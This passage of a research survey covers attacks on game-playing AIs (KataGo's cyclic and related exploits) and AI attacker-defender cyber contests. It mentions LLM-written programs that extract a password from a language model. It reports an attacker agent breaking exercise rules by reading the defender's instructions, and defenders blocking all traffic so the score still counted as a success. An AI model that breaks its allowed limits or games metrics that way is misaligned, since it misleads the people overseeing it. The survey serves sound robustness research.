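| Game's built-in opponent only | Not rated | 99% / 99% |

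Every agent here lost at least 88% of its games to an exploiter, whereas an unexploitable agent would lose only about half. People could also beat the agents fairly consistently by defending and kicking low at the right moment.

The researchers conclude that methods such as league training and PSRO improve robustness, and both did slightly better than training against the built-in opponent. But two agents that learned only against each other, with no population and much less training, were about as hard to exploit. The league used about 14 times as many training steps, which improved its ratings but did not make its best agent clearly more robust.

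In theory, PSRO makes the final mixture of agents robust, but not necessarily any single member, so this result doesn't refute the theory. An opponent trained against one agent may do much worse when it can't tell which member of the population it will face. The league was also tiny compared with AlphaStar's. Still, the test shows that the strongest agent from a population can be easy to beat.

Another test compared agents of nearly equal strength at Legends of Code and Magic, a card game built for AI competitions. ByteRL, the reigning champion, chooses its actions with a neural network and doesn't search ahead. In *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks in Legends of Code and Magic*, Rubin (2026) built an agent that samples the cards its opponent might hold and searches for a good plan for the turn. In one setting, it won 50.5% of its games against ByteRL.

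Rubin then trained attackers against frozen versions of both programs. The attackers won 90.1% of games against ByteRL but only 61.9% against the searching agent. When the searching agent sampled more possible hands, the attackers' win rate rose to 69.3%, so more search did not always make the agent harder to beat.

The comparison somewhat favours the searching agent, which knew its opponent's full deck list in the attack tests but not in the even match against ByteRL. The results are still good evidence that an agent's record against one opponent is a poor measure of how exploitable it is. The extra protection came from searching during play, and Rubin did not test whether training against a population would also have provided it.

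### Strategies written by language models

League exploiters usually change a strategy in small steps, which makes it hard to discover a completely different one. In *Foundation Model Self-Play*, Dharna, Lu and Clune (2025) have a language model write each new strategy as a computer program. The model can, for example, replace a simple rule with a search algorithm in one step.

They tested four versions of the method. The simplest keeps one program per side and asks the model to improve it based on its results against the opponent. The second collects programs that differ from earlier ones, regardless of how well they play. The third, called *quality-diversity self-play*, also keeps any program that is new, but when a program closely resembles an existing one, it keeps only the better of the two. The fourth asks for new programs without giving the model any results, to show how much it can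 do from existing knowledge.

In Car Tag, a fast car with a wide turning circle chases a slower opponent that can turn instantly. GPT-4o wrote 250 programs for each side. Some programs predicted the opponent's position from its past movements, while others simulated possible moves before choosing one. The quality-diversity version covered the widest range of successful strategies. Its best pursuers matched or beat the human-written ones, and its best evaders matched the strongest human-written evader.

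But the differences between the four versions' champions were not statistically significant. Even the version without feedback produced strong pursuers, probably because the language model had already learned about similar control problems from textbooks and published code.

Feedback helped more in a second game, where programs tried to make a language model reveal a password. All three versions with feedback found ways past six of seven defences, while the version without it reliably beat only two. The researchers then had the model write new defences, which stopped a fixed set of 18 successful attackers within ten rounds. They did not freeze the new defences and train fresh attackers against them, so it is unknown how exploitable those defences are.

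## Go programs and the opponents trained to beat them

An *adversarial policy* is a policy trained only to beat one particular agent, called the *victim*. The exploiters in the Street Fighter II tests are examples.

In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) attacked agents that had learned by self-play to control simulated human bodies in contests such as wrestling and football. An adversary could often win just by getting the victim to change its movements slightly. But these agents performed below human level, which may be why they were easy to beat.

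Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, tested that explanation on KataGo, the strongest Go program then available to the public. They chose it because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit. Their adversary beat it in 97% of games.

### How KataGo plays

In Go, Black and White take turns placing stones on the crossings of a 19-by-19 grid. Neighbouring stones of the same colour form a group, and a player captures an enemy group by filling every empty point next to it. The game ends when both players pass in a row, and whoever controls more of the board wins. Both players can see the whole board, so neither needs to bluff.

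KataGo's neural network takes a position and estimates which moves are promising and how likely each side is to win. The program then searches by playing out promising moves and applying the network to the positions they lead to. In Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, a March 2026 interview, KataGo's creator explains that the network plays better with search than without it. KataGo therefore plays against itself using search, trains the network to predict the moves that the search chose, and repeats the process with the better network.

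Researchers measure search in *visits*, roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move. Without search, the version that Wang and colleagues attacked plays about as well as a top-100 European player. With 4,096 visits, it is much stronger than the best human players.

### Victim-play

Wang and colleagues call their training method *victim-play*. The adversary plays against a frozen copy of KataGo and learns only from its own moves, because it is meant to exploit the victim rather than imitate it. The adversary can run the victim's network on any position but can't read its weights. Anyone who can run a copy of a program has at least this much access.

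The adversary's network starts out random and would lose almost every game against full-strength KataGo, so it first plays an early version saved during KataGo's training. Once it wins often enough, it moves on to later versions and then to opponents that search more. The network is also trained to predict details such as who will own each point on the board, so it can learn even from a lost game.

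The adversary's search also differs from KataGo's. A program trained by self-play looks ahead using its own network to predict both players' moves. The adversary uses its own network for its own moves and the victim's network for the victim's moves. Suppose a trap wins the game if the victim overlooks it and loses otherwise. If the adversary's network would overlook the trap 5% of the time and the victim's network would overlook it 90% of the time, an ordinary search estimates the trap's chance of success at 5%, while the adversary's search estimates it at 90%.

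The standard version of this search models the victim as playing directly from its network, although the real victim also searches. A more accurate version repeats the victim's whole search at every step, which multiplies the computation by the victim's number of visits. Wang and colleagues used the standard version for their main results, with 600 visits per move for the adversary, and found that more visits did not help.

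### The pass attack

The first adversary took one corner of the board and scattered a few stones across the much larger area that KataGo controlled. These stones had no realistic chance of survival, so human players would normally agree to remove them before counting the score. KataGo passed, the adversary passed too, and the game ended.

KataGo had trained under simplified rules designed for computers. Under these rules, every stone left on the board counts, and a player gets no points for an empty area that touches both players' stones. The adversary scored for its corner, while KataGo lost because it scored nothing for the empty points around the adversary's stray stones.

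This *pass attack* beat KataGo in 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. Training the attack took only 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo. When KataGo searched with just eight visits, it lost only 15% of games to the standard adversary, but 88% to a version that simulated KataGo's full search.

Wang and colleagues then blocked the attack by stopping KataGo from passing while the result could still change. The adversary lost all 1,000 games against the patched program, which was about as strong as before in ordinary play.

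### The cyclic attack

A second adversary, trained against the patched program, found a flaw that has proved much harder to repair. The *cyclic attack* works as follows:

1. The adversary builds a small group where KataGo can surround it.
2. KataGo surrounds it, and KataGo's stones join up to form a ring.
3. The adversary surrounds the ring from the outside and gradually fills the empty points next to it.
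4. The adversary captures the whole ring, which usually decides the game.

KataGo could save the ring by first capturing the small group inside it, as an amateur would. According to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, it has many opportunities to do this but plays elsewhere. For most of the game, it estimates its chance of winning at more than 99%. Often that estimate collapses only one move before the ring is captured.

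The cyclic attack also works against the original program without the patch. The table shows how often the adversary won as KataGo searched more.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

With only 50 games, the true win rate at 10 million visits could be from about 58% to 84%. More search helps, but it isn't a practical defence because 10 million visits take over an hour per move even on high-end consumer hardware.

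An equilibrium strategy would win at least half its games against any opponent if each side played Black equally often. KataGo, at 4,096 visits, won 2.7% of its games against an opponent trained to beat it, so its exploitability is at least 47 percentage points out of a possible 50.

The adversary took 2,223 GPU-days (days of work by one V100 graphics chip) to train. Wang and colleagues estimate that this was about 14% of the computing used to train KataGo. The adversary is not a strong Go program. Tony Wang, one of the researchers and by his own account a weak amateur, has beaten it. Its wins therefore point to flaws in KataGo, whereas a stronger program might win just by playing better.

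The adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and amateurs beat the adversary. KataGo is part of this cycle even though it is one of the strongest Go players in the world. Some theorists had argued that such cycles become rare among highly skilled players, which would make self-play safer as a program improves.

### Attacks on other programs, and by people

The adversary had trained only against KataGo, but it won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs, even though its search kept predicting KataGo's moves instead of theirs. Wang notes that a person who won 3.5% of games against the world's top-ranked player would be rated in the world's top 250. The adversary loses to weak amateurs, so it could not have won these games by playing well.

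People have used the attack much more successfully. Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert on the team, learned it by studying the adversary's games and then played without a computer's help. Pelrine won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public Go server, and also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start. With that advantage, a human professional would beat practically any human or machine. Pelrine also beat KataGo and Leela Zero when each had 100,000 visits per move.

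Other players reproduced the attack against KataGo and four other programs. A player ranked 5 kyu, an intermediate amateur, also reported doing so, according to the forum thread *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*.

KataGo came out in 2019, and many professionals and enthusiasts have practised with it since. As far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited either weakness before their adversaries did. Matches against people, like those Ataraxos played, can therefore fail to reveal serious weaknesses.

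### Three measures of robustness

The attack is simple enough for people to learn, and they can easily explain to a beginner how to stop it. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2025) therefore expected that a superhuman program could learn to stop it too. They tested three defences and proposed three measures of success.

A program has *human robustness* if nobody can lead it into a losing blunder that a person would avoid. The test uses an imaginary observer who knows everything about the game and may hand some of the program's decisions to a person of ordinary skill. The program fails if that person would consistently and deliberately do much better. KataGo fails because an amateur who took over in time would capture the group inside the ring.

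*Training-compute robustness* is the cost of the cheapest successful attack. For a program *π*, it is

$$R_p(\pi) = \min_{T}\big\{\text{compute}(T) : P(\pi_T \text{ beats } \pi) \ge 1 - p\big\}$$

where *T* is a way of training an adversary, *π*_T is the resulting adversary, and *p* is the largest share of games that the victim may still win. The adversary may use no more computing per move than the victim does. The original cyclic attack won 97% of games at 4,096 visits, so for *p* = 0.03 KataGo's robustness is at most 2,223 GPU-days. It may be far lower, since nobody can rule out a cheaper attack. For *p* = 0.5, it can't exceed the cost of training KataGo itself, because a copy of KataGo would win half the games.

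*Inference-compute robustness* measures how quickly the program starts to beat an adversary as it searches more. Tseng and colleagues compare this with how much extra search the program needs to beat a copy of itself whose search stays fixed. If it needs more extra search to beat the adversary than to beat the copy, it is not correcting its mistakes efficiently.

### Training on hand-made positions

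KataGo's developers adopted the first defence in December 2022, when they began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from hand-made positions in which a cyclic attack was already under way. They later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent as players reported new examples. By May 2023, the original adversary lost all 50 of its games against a version of KataGo that used only 32 visits.

The improvement was slow. Wu, posting as lightvector in the forum thread, wrote that the network had mainly improved in positions a few moves before the capture. Training would have to extend that improvement, over successive networks, to earlier positions where KataGo could still avoid the trap.

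Wang and colleagues trained their adversary for another 1,155 GPU-days against KataGo networks that had practised on these positions. It used a slightly different ring and won 47% of games against the May 2023 network at 4,096 visits, and 17.5% at 100,000 visits.

Tseng and colleagues repeated this against newer networks, which had trained more than twice as much on the hand-made positions. An adversary won 65% of games against the December 2023 network at 4,096 visits. KataGo's developers then added positions from that attack to the training data. Another adversary, which led KataGo to build a longer and larger ring, won 75% of games against the May 2024 network. It still won 56% when KataGo used 65,536 visits.

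The December 2023 network was also vulnerable to a new kind of attack that didn't use a ring. In the *gift attack*, KataGo places two stones where the adversary can capture them. This is sometimes safe because the player can immediately capture a stone in return. But most versions of Go forbid moves that repeat an earlier whole-board position, and the adversary arranges the stones so that this rule blocks KataGo's recapture. One of the adversary's groups that had seemed lost then survives, and KataGo loses the game.

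KataGo had trained with this rule, and its network's input marks each move the rule forbids. Even without the rule, the gift would not have helped KataGo. The attack won 91% of games against KataGo at 512 visits, where KataGo is already superhuman, but it became much less effective when KataGo searched more.

### Nine rounds of attack and defence

In the second defence, the examples came from a trained adversary rather than from people. Tseng and colleagues began with the original KataGo and the original cyclic adversary. In each of nine rounds, KataGo played 18% of its training games against a frozen copy of the latest adversary and the rest against itself. Once KataGo stopped improving, they froze it and trained the adversary to beat the new version.

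KataGo quickly learned to win more than 95% of games against each adversary with 256 visits, though it rarely reached 100%, even against opponents that played ordinary Go very badly. It also continued to beat earlier adversaries, partly because its training data still included games from every earlier round. This kept the players from cycling through the same strategies, as they can in simple self-play.

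The ninth adversary, which the researchers trained for longer than the others, won 59% of games against the final KataGo at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. It still used a ring, this time with a very small group inside. A person would find the variations between rounds trivial, but training KataGo against one did not prepare it properly for the next.

Tseng and colleagues then tested the final KataGo against an attacker that had not been part of the nine rounds. They started from a version of the original adversary that had not yet learned the cyclic attack. During training, it learned its own ring-based attack. *Beyond the Board* (2024), an article about the project, describes how this adversary leaves many groups in *atari*, meaning the opponent could capture them on the next move. KataGo doesn't capture them, and eventually it fills the last empty point next to its own ring, which lets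 the adversary capture the ring.

This *atari attack*, trained with less than 5% as much compute as the defence, won 81% of games when KataGo had 512 visits. At 4,096 visits it won only 4%, and further training did not help, whereas the original adversary had won 97% of games against the undefended KataGo at that setting. So nine rounds of training had made KataGo much better at using search to escape some unfamiliar attacks, though not the ninth adversary's attack.

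The defence also seems to have made KataGo somewhat weaker in ordinary play. The original program won 66% of games against the final defended version when both used 4,096 visits.

### A transformer instead of a convolutional network

KataGo and the other programs that lost to the cyclic attack probably all used convolutional neural networks. Each layer mainly combines information from neighbouring points, so the network may have trouble with a ring that stretches across the board. A transformer, the type of network behind large language models, can relate any two points directly.

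For the third defence, Tseng and colleagues trained a transformer to play Go entirely by self-play. With 32,768 visits, it played at about the level of the best human players and won two of three games against professionals. An adversary trained further against it still won 78% of games at 65,536 visits. Even the original adversary won 2.5% of games when the transformer had 512 visits. The transformer misjudged rings on boards as small as 11 by 11, where distance should matter much less.

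The table compares the new attacks on all three defences. The last column shows the attacker's total training compute divided by the victim's.

| Defence | Attack | Attacker's wins (victim's visits) | Attacker's compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-made positions, December 2023 | Gift | 91% (512) | 6% |
| Hand-made positions, December 2023 | Cyclic | 65% (4,096), 27% (65,536) | 13% |
| Hand-made positions, May 2024 | Cyclic, larger ring | 75% (4,096), 56% (65,536) | 9% |
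| Nine rounds | Cyclic, ninth adversary | 59% (4,096), 42% (65,536) | 26% |
| Nine rounds | Cyclic, atari | 81% (512), 4% (4,096) | 5% |
| Transformer | Cyclic, dense positions | 78% (65,536) | 467% |

The transformer's figure looks much better than the others mainly because its training took only 563 GPU-days. Most of the attacker's GPU-days went into the original attack on KataGo, and adapting that attack to the transformer took about 400 more.

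None of the defended programs was as robust as a human player, but attacking any of them took more compute than attacking an undefended one. More search helped considerably against the gift and atari attacks. The programs needed a larger increase in search to beat the strongest adversaries than they would have needed to beat copies of themselves.

### Why programs misjudge rings

Wu originally suspected a combination of convolutional networks and scarce data. In a comment on *Go has been un-solved*, he suggested that the network judges a group by passing information about its empty neighbouring points from stone to stone. This would work in more than 99.9% of positions, so training would put little pressure on the network to learn a better method. In a ring of stones, the same information could travel all the way round and be counted again.

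The transformer experiment shows that convolutional networks can't be the whole explanation. Wu had also added parts to KataGo's network that combine information from the whole board, so it was not purely local. Tseng and colleagues do not rule out that a much deeper transformer, or some other design, would solve the problem.

Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, had some success with a different mixture of the two network types, alternating convolutional and transformer layers. Using 24 recorded games of the cyclic attack, they estimated that it would succeed 24% of the time against the mixed network, compared with 70% against a purely convolutional one. However, they did not train a new adversary against the mixed network, and KataGo had also defended well against recorded attacks before new ones beat it.

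Tseng and colleagues consider self-play the most likely remaining cause. A program that always plays an opponent with its own habits may never learn to defend a ring of stones, because neither side has learned to attack one.

Ju and colleagues' results suggest that self-play can't be the whole explanation either. Both of their networks learned from a million games between strong human players, but the convolutional one still misjudged rings, which are rare in human games too. The evidence fits a more general explanation, that networks learn rules that work in common positions and apply them to rare positions where the rules fail.

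Wu gave an example of such a rule in the 2026 interview. A group in Go is safe if it encloses two separate empty points, called eyes. Players usually judge whether an eye is real by the four points diagonally next to it. If the opponent controls two of them, the eye is normally false. But a ring can survive with two eyes that both look false by this rule. This confuses people at first too, but they usually understand it after one explanation, whereas a network seems to need a great many examples.

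Covering every case would take an enormous number of examples, because rings vary in size and in how many empty points they touch, and they can be in capturing races with several other groups at once. Wu said that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the positions it used to get wrong, but that some unusual combination will still defeat it. He called the research problem "still unsolved".

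Researchers could test the self-play explanation directly by training a Go program with another method and then attacking it. Tseng and colleagues suggest population training or the method behind DeepNash, either of which might find the cyclic attack during training. Neither is certain to work, because newly trained exploiters often beat the league-trained agents in Street Fighter II.

### Victims that keep learning

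All these adversaries trained against a victim that could not adapt to their attacks. The results may therefore understate how well regularly updated programs resist attack, because users may have moved to a new version by the time an attacker has spent months training against the old one.

KataGo's history partly supports this objection. A small number of hand-made positions eventually stopped the original adversary. In the nine-round experiment, training the attackers took 18 times as much computing as training the defender, so a developer who sees each new attack can respond with a fraction of the computing the attacker needed.

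Attackers don't have to start again after each update to a Go program. The adversary that beat KataGo's May 2024 network was first trained against versions from a year earlier, and needed only about 290 more GPU-days to adapt. KataGo's training had used about 8,000 GPU-days in the previous five months, although most of that went towards general strength. Attackers can also keep a new method secret until they need it, and people can use an attack developed on a public program against a private one they have never been able to copy.

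Many programs stay fixed after release, so a frozen victim is a realistic test for them. For a program that keeps learning, the tests show that flaws remain after each update but not how long any particular attack would last. Tseng and colleagues suggest defences that update the victim while an attacker is still learning to exploit it, but did not test any.

### KataGo's new networks

KataGo switched to transformers in the summer of 2026. *Transformers are here*, an announcement from the Go analysis service AI Sensei, reports that the new networks give significantly stronger analysis at about the same speed, with fewer misreadings of complicated fights.

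As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published an attack trained against these networks. They are far stronger than the transformer that Tseng and colleagues built, so its failure doesn't prove that they are vulnerable. Their better play in ordinary fights doesn't show that they are safe either, since the original KataGo was already superhuman when the cyclic attack beat it.

### Shin Jin-seo's handicap match

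In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo of South Korea, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo two games to one in Seoul. Shin had a two-stone handicap, meaning he started each game with two black stones already on the board. He lost the first game, won the second by 4.5 points, and won the third by 11.5 points. Cheon (2026), in *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승*, reports that his win in the second game made him the first professional to beat KataGo in an official game.

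The time limits also favoured Shin. He had five hours per game, then 30 seconds for each further move, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move. The organisers stopped KataGo from calculating during his turns, according to the Yangcheng Evening News's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026).

The two stones were worth about 17 points, and Shin planned to protect that lead in the second game. He chose the "flying dagger", an opening with a very long standard sequence of moves. It settled a large part of the board early and left KataGo less room to catch up. Shin said afterwards that the opening had gone to plan but that he later thought he was losing. He survived KataGo's counterattack in the middle of the game and played the ending accurately.

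KataGo opened differently in the third game. The Hong Kong Economic Journal's *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026) describes the game as a contest over territory without fierce fighting. At the start, a computer estimated that Shin was 18.5 points ahead and had a 99% chance of winning. His task was harder than that estimate suggests, since he had already lost one game with the same handicap.

Shin won by playing Go extremely well and keeping the advantage he received at the start. An adversarial policy needs no advantage and can play badly, as long as it draws its victim into a mistake it can exploit. Pelrine beat a KataGo bot after giving it nine stones, while Shin, the best player in the world, needed two stones to win a match by conventional means. Shin's result therefore gives a rough estimate of how far KataGo is ahead of the best people in ordinary play, since the match had only three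 games and unequal thinking time.

Shin may still have chosen the flying dagger opening partly because of KataGo's weaknesses, since earlier Go programs often misplayed it. But the opening is also respected in games between professionals, and Shin had to outplay KataGo for many moves after it to keep his lead.

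## AI attackers against AI defenders in computer networks

The Go adversaries trained against victims that could not respond to them. In a computer network, both sides can act at the same time, so a defender may notice and stop an attack before it succeeds. The trained defenders in simulators such as CybORG mostly faced scripted attackers. Researchers have also run contests on real software in which programs on both sides choose their own actions.

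### The Cyber Grand Challenge

DARPA, the US military's research agency, held the first large contest of this kind in Las Vegas in August 2016. Seven programs competed in the final of its Cyber Grand Challenge for a first prize of $2 million, and nobody could help them once play started. The final ran on a purpose-built network with no outside connection, as Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues note in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026).

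It was an *attack-and-defence contest*, in which each team protects its own services while attacking the others'. All seven programs ran copies of the same services, which DARPA had written for the contest and deliberately given hidden flaws. A program that found a flaw could repair its own copy, attack its rivals' copies, or both.

In each round, a program's score for a service was a product of three numbers:

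$$\text{score} = \text{availability} \times \text{security} \times \text{evaluation}$$

Availability ranged from 0 to 100 and fell if the service became slow or stopped doing its job. Security was 2 if no rival broke into the service during the round and 1 otherwise. Evaluation was 1 plus the fraction of rivals that the program broke into through that service. The maximum score was 100 × 2 × 2 = 400.

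Installing a patch took the service offline for a round. Because the score was a product, the program earned nothing for that service in that round, even if it was successfully attacking all six rivals. It therefore had to decide whether each patch was worth the downtime.

Suppose a program isn't attacking anyone through a service, so its evaluation is 1. It earns 200 points in a safe round and 100 in a round with a break-in. It has a patch that stops all break-ins but slows the service, lowering availability to 95. If it installs the patch, it earns 0 points in the first round and 190 in each later one. If a rival has been breaking in every round, the program is better off by the third round than it would be without the patch. If nobody else has found the flaw, the program loses 200 points in the first round and 10 in each later one by patching.

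The program usually wouldn't know which of these was true. If the chance of a break-in is *q* in each round, the patch gains an average of

$$190 - (200 - 100q) = 100q - 10$$

points per round after the first. It can pay off only if *q* is above 10%. When *q* is 30%, the gain is 20 points per round, and the program needs nine such rounds to recover the 170 points it lost while the service was offline.

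Patching a flaw could also reveal it to rivals, because the organisers let every team examine the others' patched software. A rival could compare the patched version with the original, find the flaw, and use it against teams that hadn't repaired it. It could also copy the patch, though the copy might contain a trap. An attack could likewise reveal a flaw the victim had missed, since the victim could study the traffic. A program that found a flaw early therefore had some reason to keep it secret, but waiting gave the others time to find it too.

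The winner was Mayhem, from ForAllSecure, a company founded by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University. A fault stopped it from submitting patches and attacks for much of the second half, but its services kept running and earned enough points to win. Mayhem then competed against 14 human teams at the DEF CON hacking conference and finished last.

### Language models in attack-and-defence contests

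Language models can now play both roles without special-purpose tools for finding flaws. Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, ran 23 matches between teams of agents on a commercial hacking platform. Each team had an attacking agent and a defending agent, all based on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. The two teams in a match were given identical machines with deliberate security flaws. The defender had full control of its own team's machine, while the attacker started with only the address of the other team's machine.

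Each match lasted 15 minutes. A team could earn up to 300 points by capturing *flags*, pieces of secret text that prove an attacker got in, and up to 200 for keeping its services running. Two teams played in each match, which gave the researchers 46 results for each role.

| Outcome | Share of teams |
|---|---|
| Attacker broke into the other machine | 28.3% |
| Defender repaired at least one flaw | 54.3% |
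| Defender also kept its services fully available | 23.9% |
| Defender did both, and nobody broke in | 15.2% |

Defenders repaired flaws more often than attackers broke in, a statistically significant difference. But more than half of the successful defenders failed to keep their services fully available. They often changed settings unrelated to the flaw, such as those for remote login. When uptime counted toward success, the defenders' success rate was not significantly different from the attackers'.

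Balassone and colleagues call this near-parity and present it as evidence against the view that AI inevitably favours attackers, but the sample is too small to establish parity. The attackers' true success rate could be anywhere from 14 percentage points below the defenders' to 22 points above it. The comparison also depends on how success is defined. Attackers failed to break in 72% of the time, and an owner who cared only about keeping intruders out would count each of those failures as a successful defence.

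Twelve of the matches were draws, most often because neither team captured a flag or lost any uptime. Based on the scores of the 11 matches with a winner, ten teams lost on uptime because their own services failed, and one lost because its opponent captured more flags. In two of the ten matches decided by uptime, each team had captured one flag.

The short time limit probably helped the defenders, because attackers who got in had little time to go further. Outside a contest, an organisation may take weeks to install a patch, while an attacker can keep trying. People had to redirect some agents when they got stuck, so the matches weren't fully automatic.

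### Defenders on larger networks

Security teams practise on *cyber ranges*, simulated networks built for testing attack and defence. Most ranges are static, so nothing on the network reacts to the attacker. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (April 2026), Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues added defending agents that could strengthen the network, watch for intruders and respond to them.

In every test with a defender, the attacker was an agent based on Claude Opus 4.6. It had standard security tools and an entry point but no map of the network. The defender was based on either the same model or alias2-mini, a smaller model that organisations can run on their own computers.

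The first tests used two networks, one with 6 machines and one with 30. In each hour-long session, the attacker tried to capture flags. The researchers tested three arrangements of defenders: a single defender on one important machine, a separate defender on every machine, and a single defender with full control of all the machines.

| Defence | Flags captured, 6 machines | Flags captured, 30 machines |
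|---|---|---|
| None | 6 of 6 | 20 of 30 |
| One defender on one machine | 4 of 6 | 18 to 21 of 30 |
| A defender on every machine | 0 of 6 | 0 of 30 |
| One defender controlling all machines | 0 of 6 | 0 of 30 |

A defender on one machine did little good because the attacker could go around it. On the larger network, ten web servers had the same flaw, so protecting one left the other nine open. A single defender in control of everything worked as well as 30 separate ones, and the model's fees were at most $6.41 per session. Alias2-mini and Opus 4.6 produced almost identical results.

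The paper reports that the share of flags captured fell from 100% to zero on both networks, but on the larger network the attacker captured only two-thirds even without defenders. More seriously, the defenders stopped the attacker by blocking so much network traffic that every server became unreachable. The score counted only captured flags, so it didn't penalise this. In the 15-minute contests, the same defenders would have lost their points for uptime, and in the Cyber Grand Challenge they would have scored zero. The result therefore doesn't show that an agent can protect a large network while people are using it.

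### Two professional ranges

The researchers then used two networks that were more realistic, both from CYBER RANGES, a company that runs exercises for governments and armed forces. One modelled a technology company, and the other, a military exercise, modelled a healthcare provider and a government agency. The defender had a map of the network, administrator passwords and a 30-minute head start. The attacker succeeded if it took full control of machines.

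| Network | Defender | Duration | Machines taken over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | None, first session | 5 h 4 min | 6 of 13 |
| Company | None, second session | 4 h 11 min | 11 of 13 |
| Company | Opus 4.6 | 12 h 9 min | 6 of 13 |
| Company | alias2-mini | 4 h 45 min | 11 of 13 |
| Military | None, first session | 4 h 10 min | 3 of 15 |
| Military | None, all sessions | About 48 h in total | All 15, and one other |
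| Military | Opus 4.6 | 6 h 53 min | 0 of 15 |
| Military | alias2-mini | 4 h 39 min | 0 of 15 |

On the company network, the Opus 4.6 defender tripled the time the attacker needed and reduced the number of machines taken over from 11 to 6. The attacker still gained control of the system that manages the company's user accounts. The defender had changed those accounts' passwords but overlooked the monitoring system, which gave the attacker a way back in.

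The 45% figure comes from the more successful of two undefended sessions. In the other, the attacker also took over only six machines, partly because some workstations crashed. The number of machines therefore varied as much between the two undefended sessions as between the defended and undefended sessions the researchers compared. The longer time is somewhat better evidence that the defender helped, but it also comes from a single defended session.

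The smaller defender noticed the attacker on the company network in about 20 minutes, compared with two hours for the Opus 4.6 defender. It also removed malicious software from an earlier break-in, which the Opus 4.6 defender had missed. However, it never changed the passwords the attacker was using, and four hours in, it locked itself out of its own machine by changing the login settings. The attacker did as well as it had with no defender.

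Both defenders had a perfect record on the military network. The Opus 4.6 defender detected the attacker after 32 minutes and shut it out 16 minutes later. The alias2-mini defender watched the wrong part of the network and put its blocking rules on its own machine, where they protected nothing else. In that case, the network's existing protections, such as strong passwords, kept the attacker out. A successful outcome is therefore weak evidence of a good defender unless researchers can trace what stopped the attack.

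With no defender, the attacker needed about 48 hours over several sessions to take over the whole military network, and it controlled only three machines after the first four hours. The defended sessions lasted five to seven hours, so they don't show whether either defender could have held out for two days.

The researchers appear to have run each defended setup only once, although they acknowledge that language-model agents behave differently from run to run. The attacker also acted conspicuously despite instructions to be stealthy, so the researchers think the tests probably overstate how well the defenders would detect a more careful intruder. Some attackers broke the rules of the exercise. One read the defender's instructions, which contained administrator passwords, on a computer the two sides shared. The researchers then put them on separate machines.

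Several of the paper's authors work for Alias Robotics, which makes alias2-mini and the software that runs the agents. Others work for CYBER RANGES, which supplied the professional networks. Both companies could benefit from a finding that cyber ranges need AI defenders and that a small model can do the job, but the paper declares no competing interests. It does report alias2-mini's failures in detail.

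### Whether both sides improve equally

A static range becomes easier as attackers improve. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues argue that a range with active defenders will stay difficult because both sides use the same kinds of model and gains in attack will be "matched by equivalent gains" in defence.

A cyber range whose defender improves should stay difficult for longer than one that never changes, but even a small difference in the rate of improvement would add up. Suppose attackers and defenders start with equal chess-style ratings. If each new generation of models adds 150 points to the attackers and 100 to the defenders, the attackers' chance of winning rises from 50% to 76% after four generations.

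The paper's comparisons suggest that a better model doesn't help both roles equally. On the networks with 6 and 30 machines, alias2-mini captured no flags as an attacker but defended as well as Opus 4.6. Attack depended heavily on the model, but the simple defence of blocking nearly everything worked about as well with either one. On the company network, where a defender had to judge what to protect, the larger model defended better.

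*Synthetic APTs* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same group, used Opus 4.6 attackers set up to imitate five known hacking groups with links to governments. It ran 20 sessions of about six hours, ten on a company network and ten on a military one, with the same two models as defenders. The attackers won all ten sessions on the company network, while all ten on the military network ended in a successful defence or a stalemate. The design of the network decided which side won, whichever model was defending.

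The attacker took over between 2 and 12 machines on the company network, depending on the session. This variation is another reason to distrust the earlier 45% reduction, which came from comparing single sessions. In eight of the ten sessions, the attacker also took over the software that the defender used to manage the machines. A powerful defensive tool can harm the defender if the attacker gets control of it.

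None of these experiments directly tests whether attackers and defenders improve equally. To test this, researchers would need to pair old and new attackers with old and new defenders on the same network and run each pairing many times. If both sides had improved equally, a new attacker would do about as well against a new defender as an old attacker did against an old one. The result might differ between networks.

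Abilities within a single role can also improve at different rates. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an evaluation by a company that tests AI models for security risks, compares OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The average success rate rose from 94% for Sol to 100% for Astra in simulated network attacks and from 85% to 100% in finding and exploiting software flaws, but only from 51% to 52% in tests of evading detection. Evasion could decide the outcome against an active defender, though it matters little on an unmonitored network.

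Even if the same models were available to attackers and defenders, the contest might still be unequal. An organisation that can't send private data to an outside company may have to rely on a smaller model. An attacker may have to get around the safeguards on the best public models, or use a weaker model that has none.

### Equilibrium on a graph of attack paths

All these agents choose their actions without calculating an equilibrium. The game *Cut-the-Rope* could be used to calculate one. It represents a network as a graph whose nodes are stages of an attack and whose links show which stage can lead to another. The attacker moves along a path towards a target, and the defender periodically inspects one node. The defender wins if the attacker is there.

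Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity AI*, a January paper with the same main title as the 2025 study of contests, connected this game to language-model agents. Their version assumes that the attacker advances a random number of steps between inspections, averaging *λ*. If the attacker started at node *θ* and is following path *π*, the probability of finding it at node *c* is

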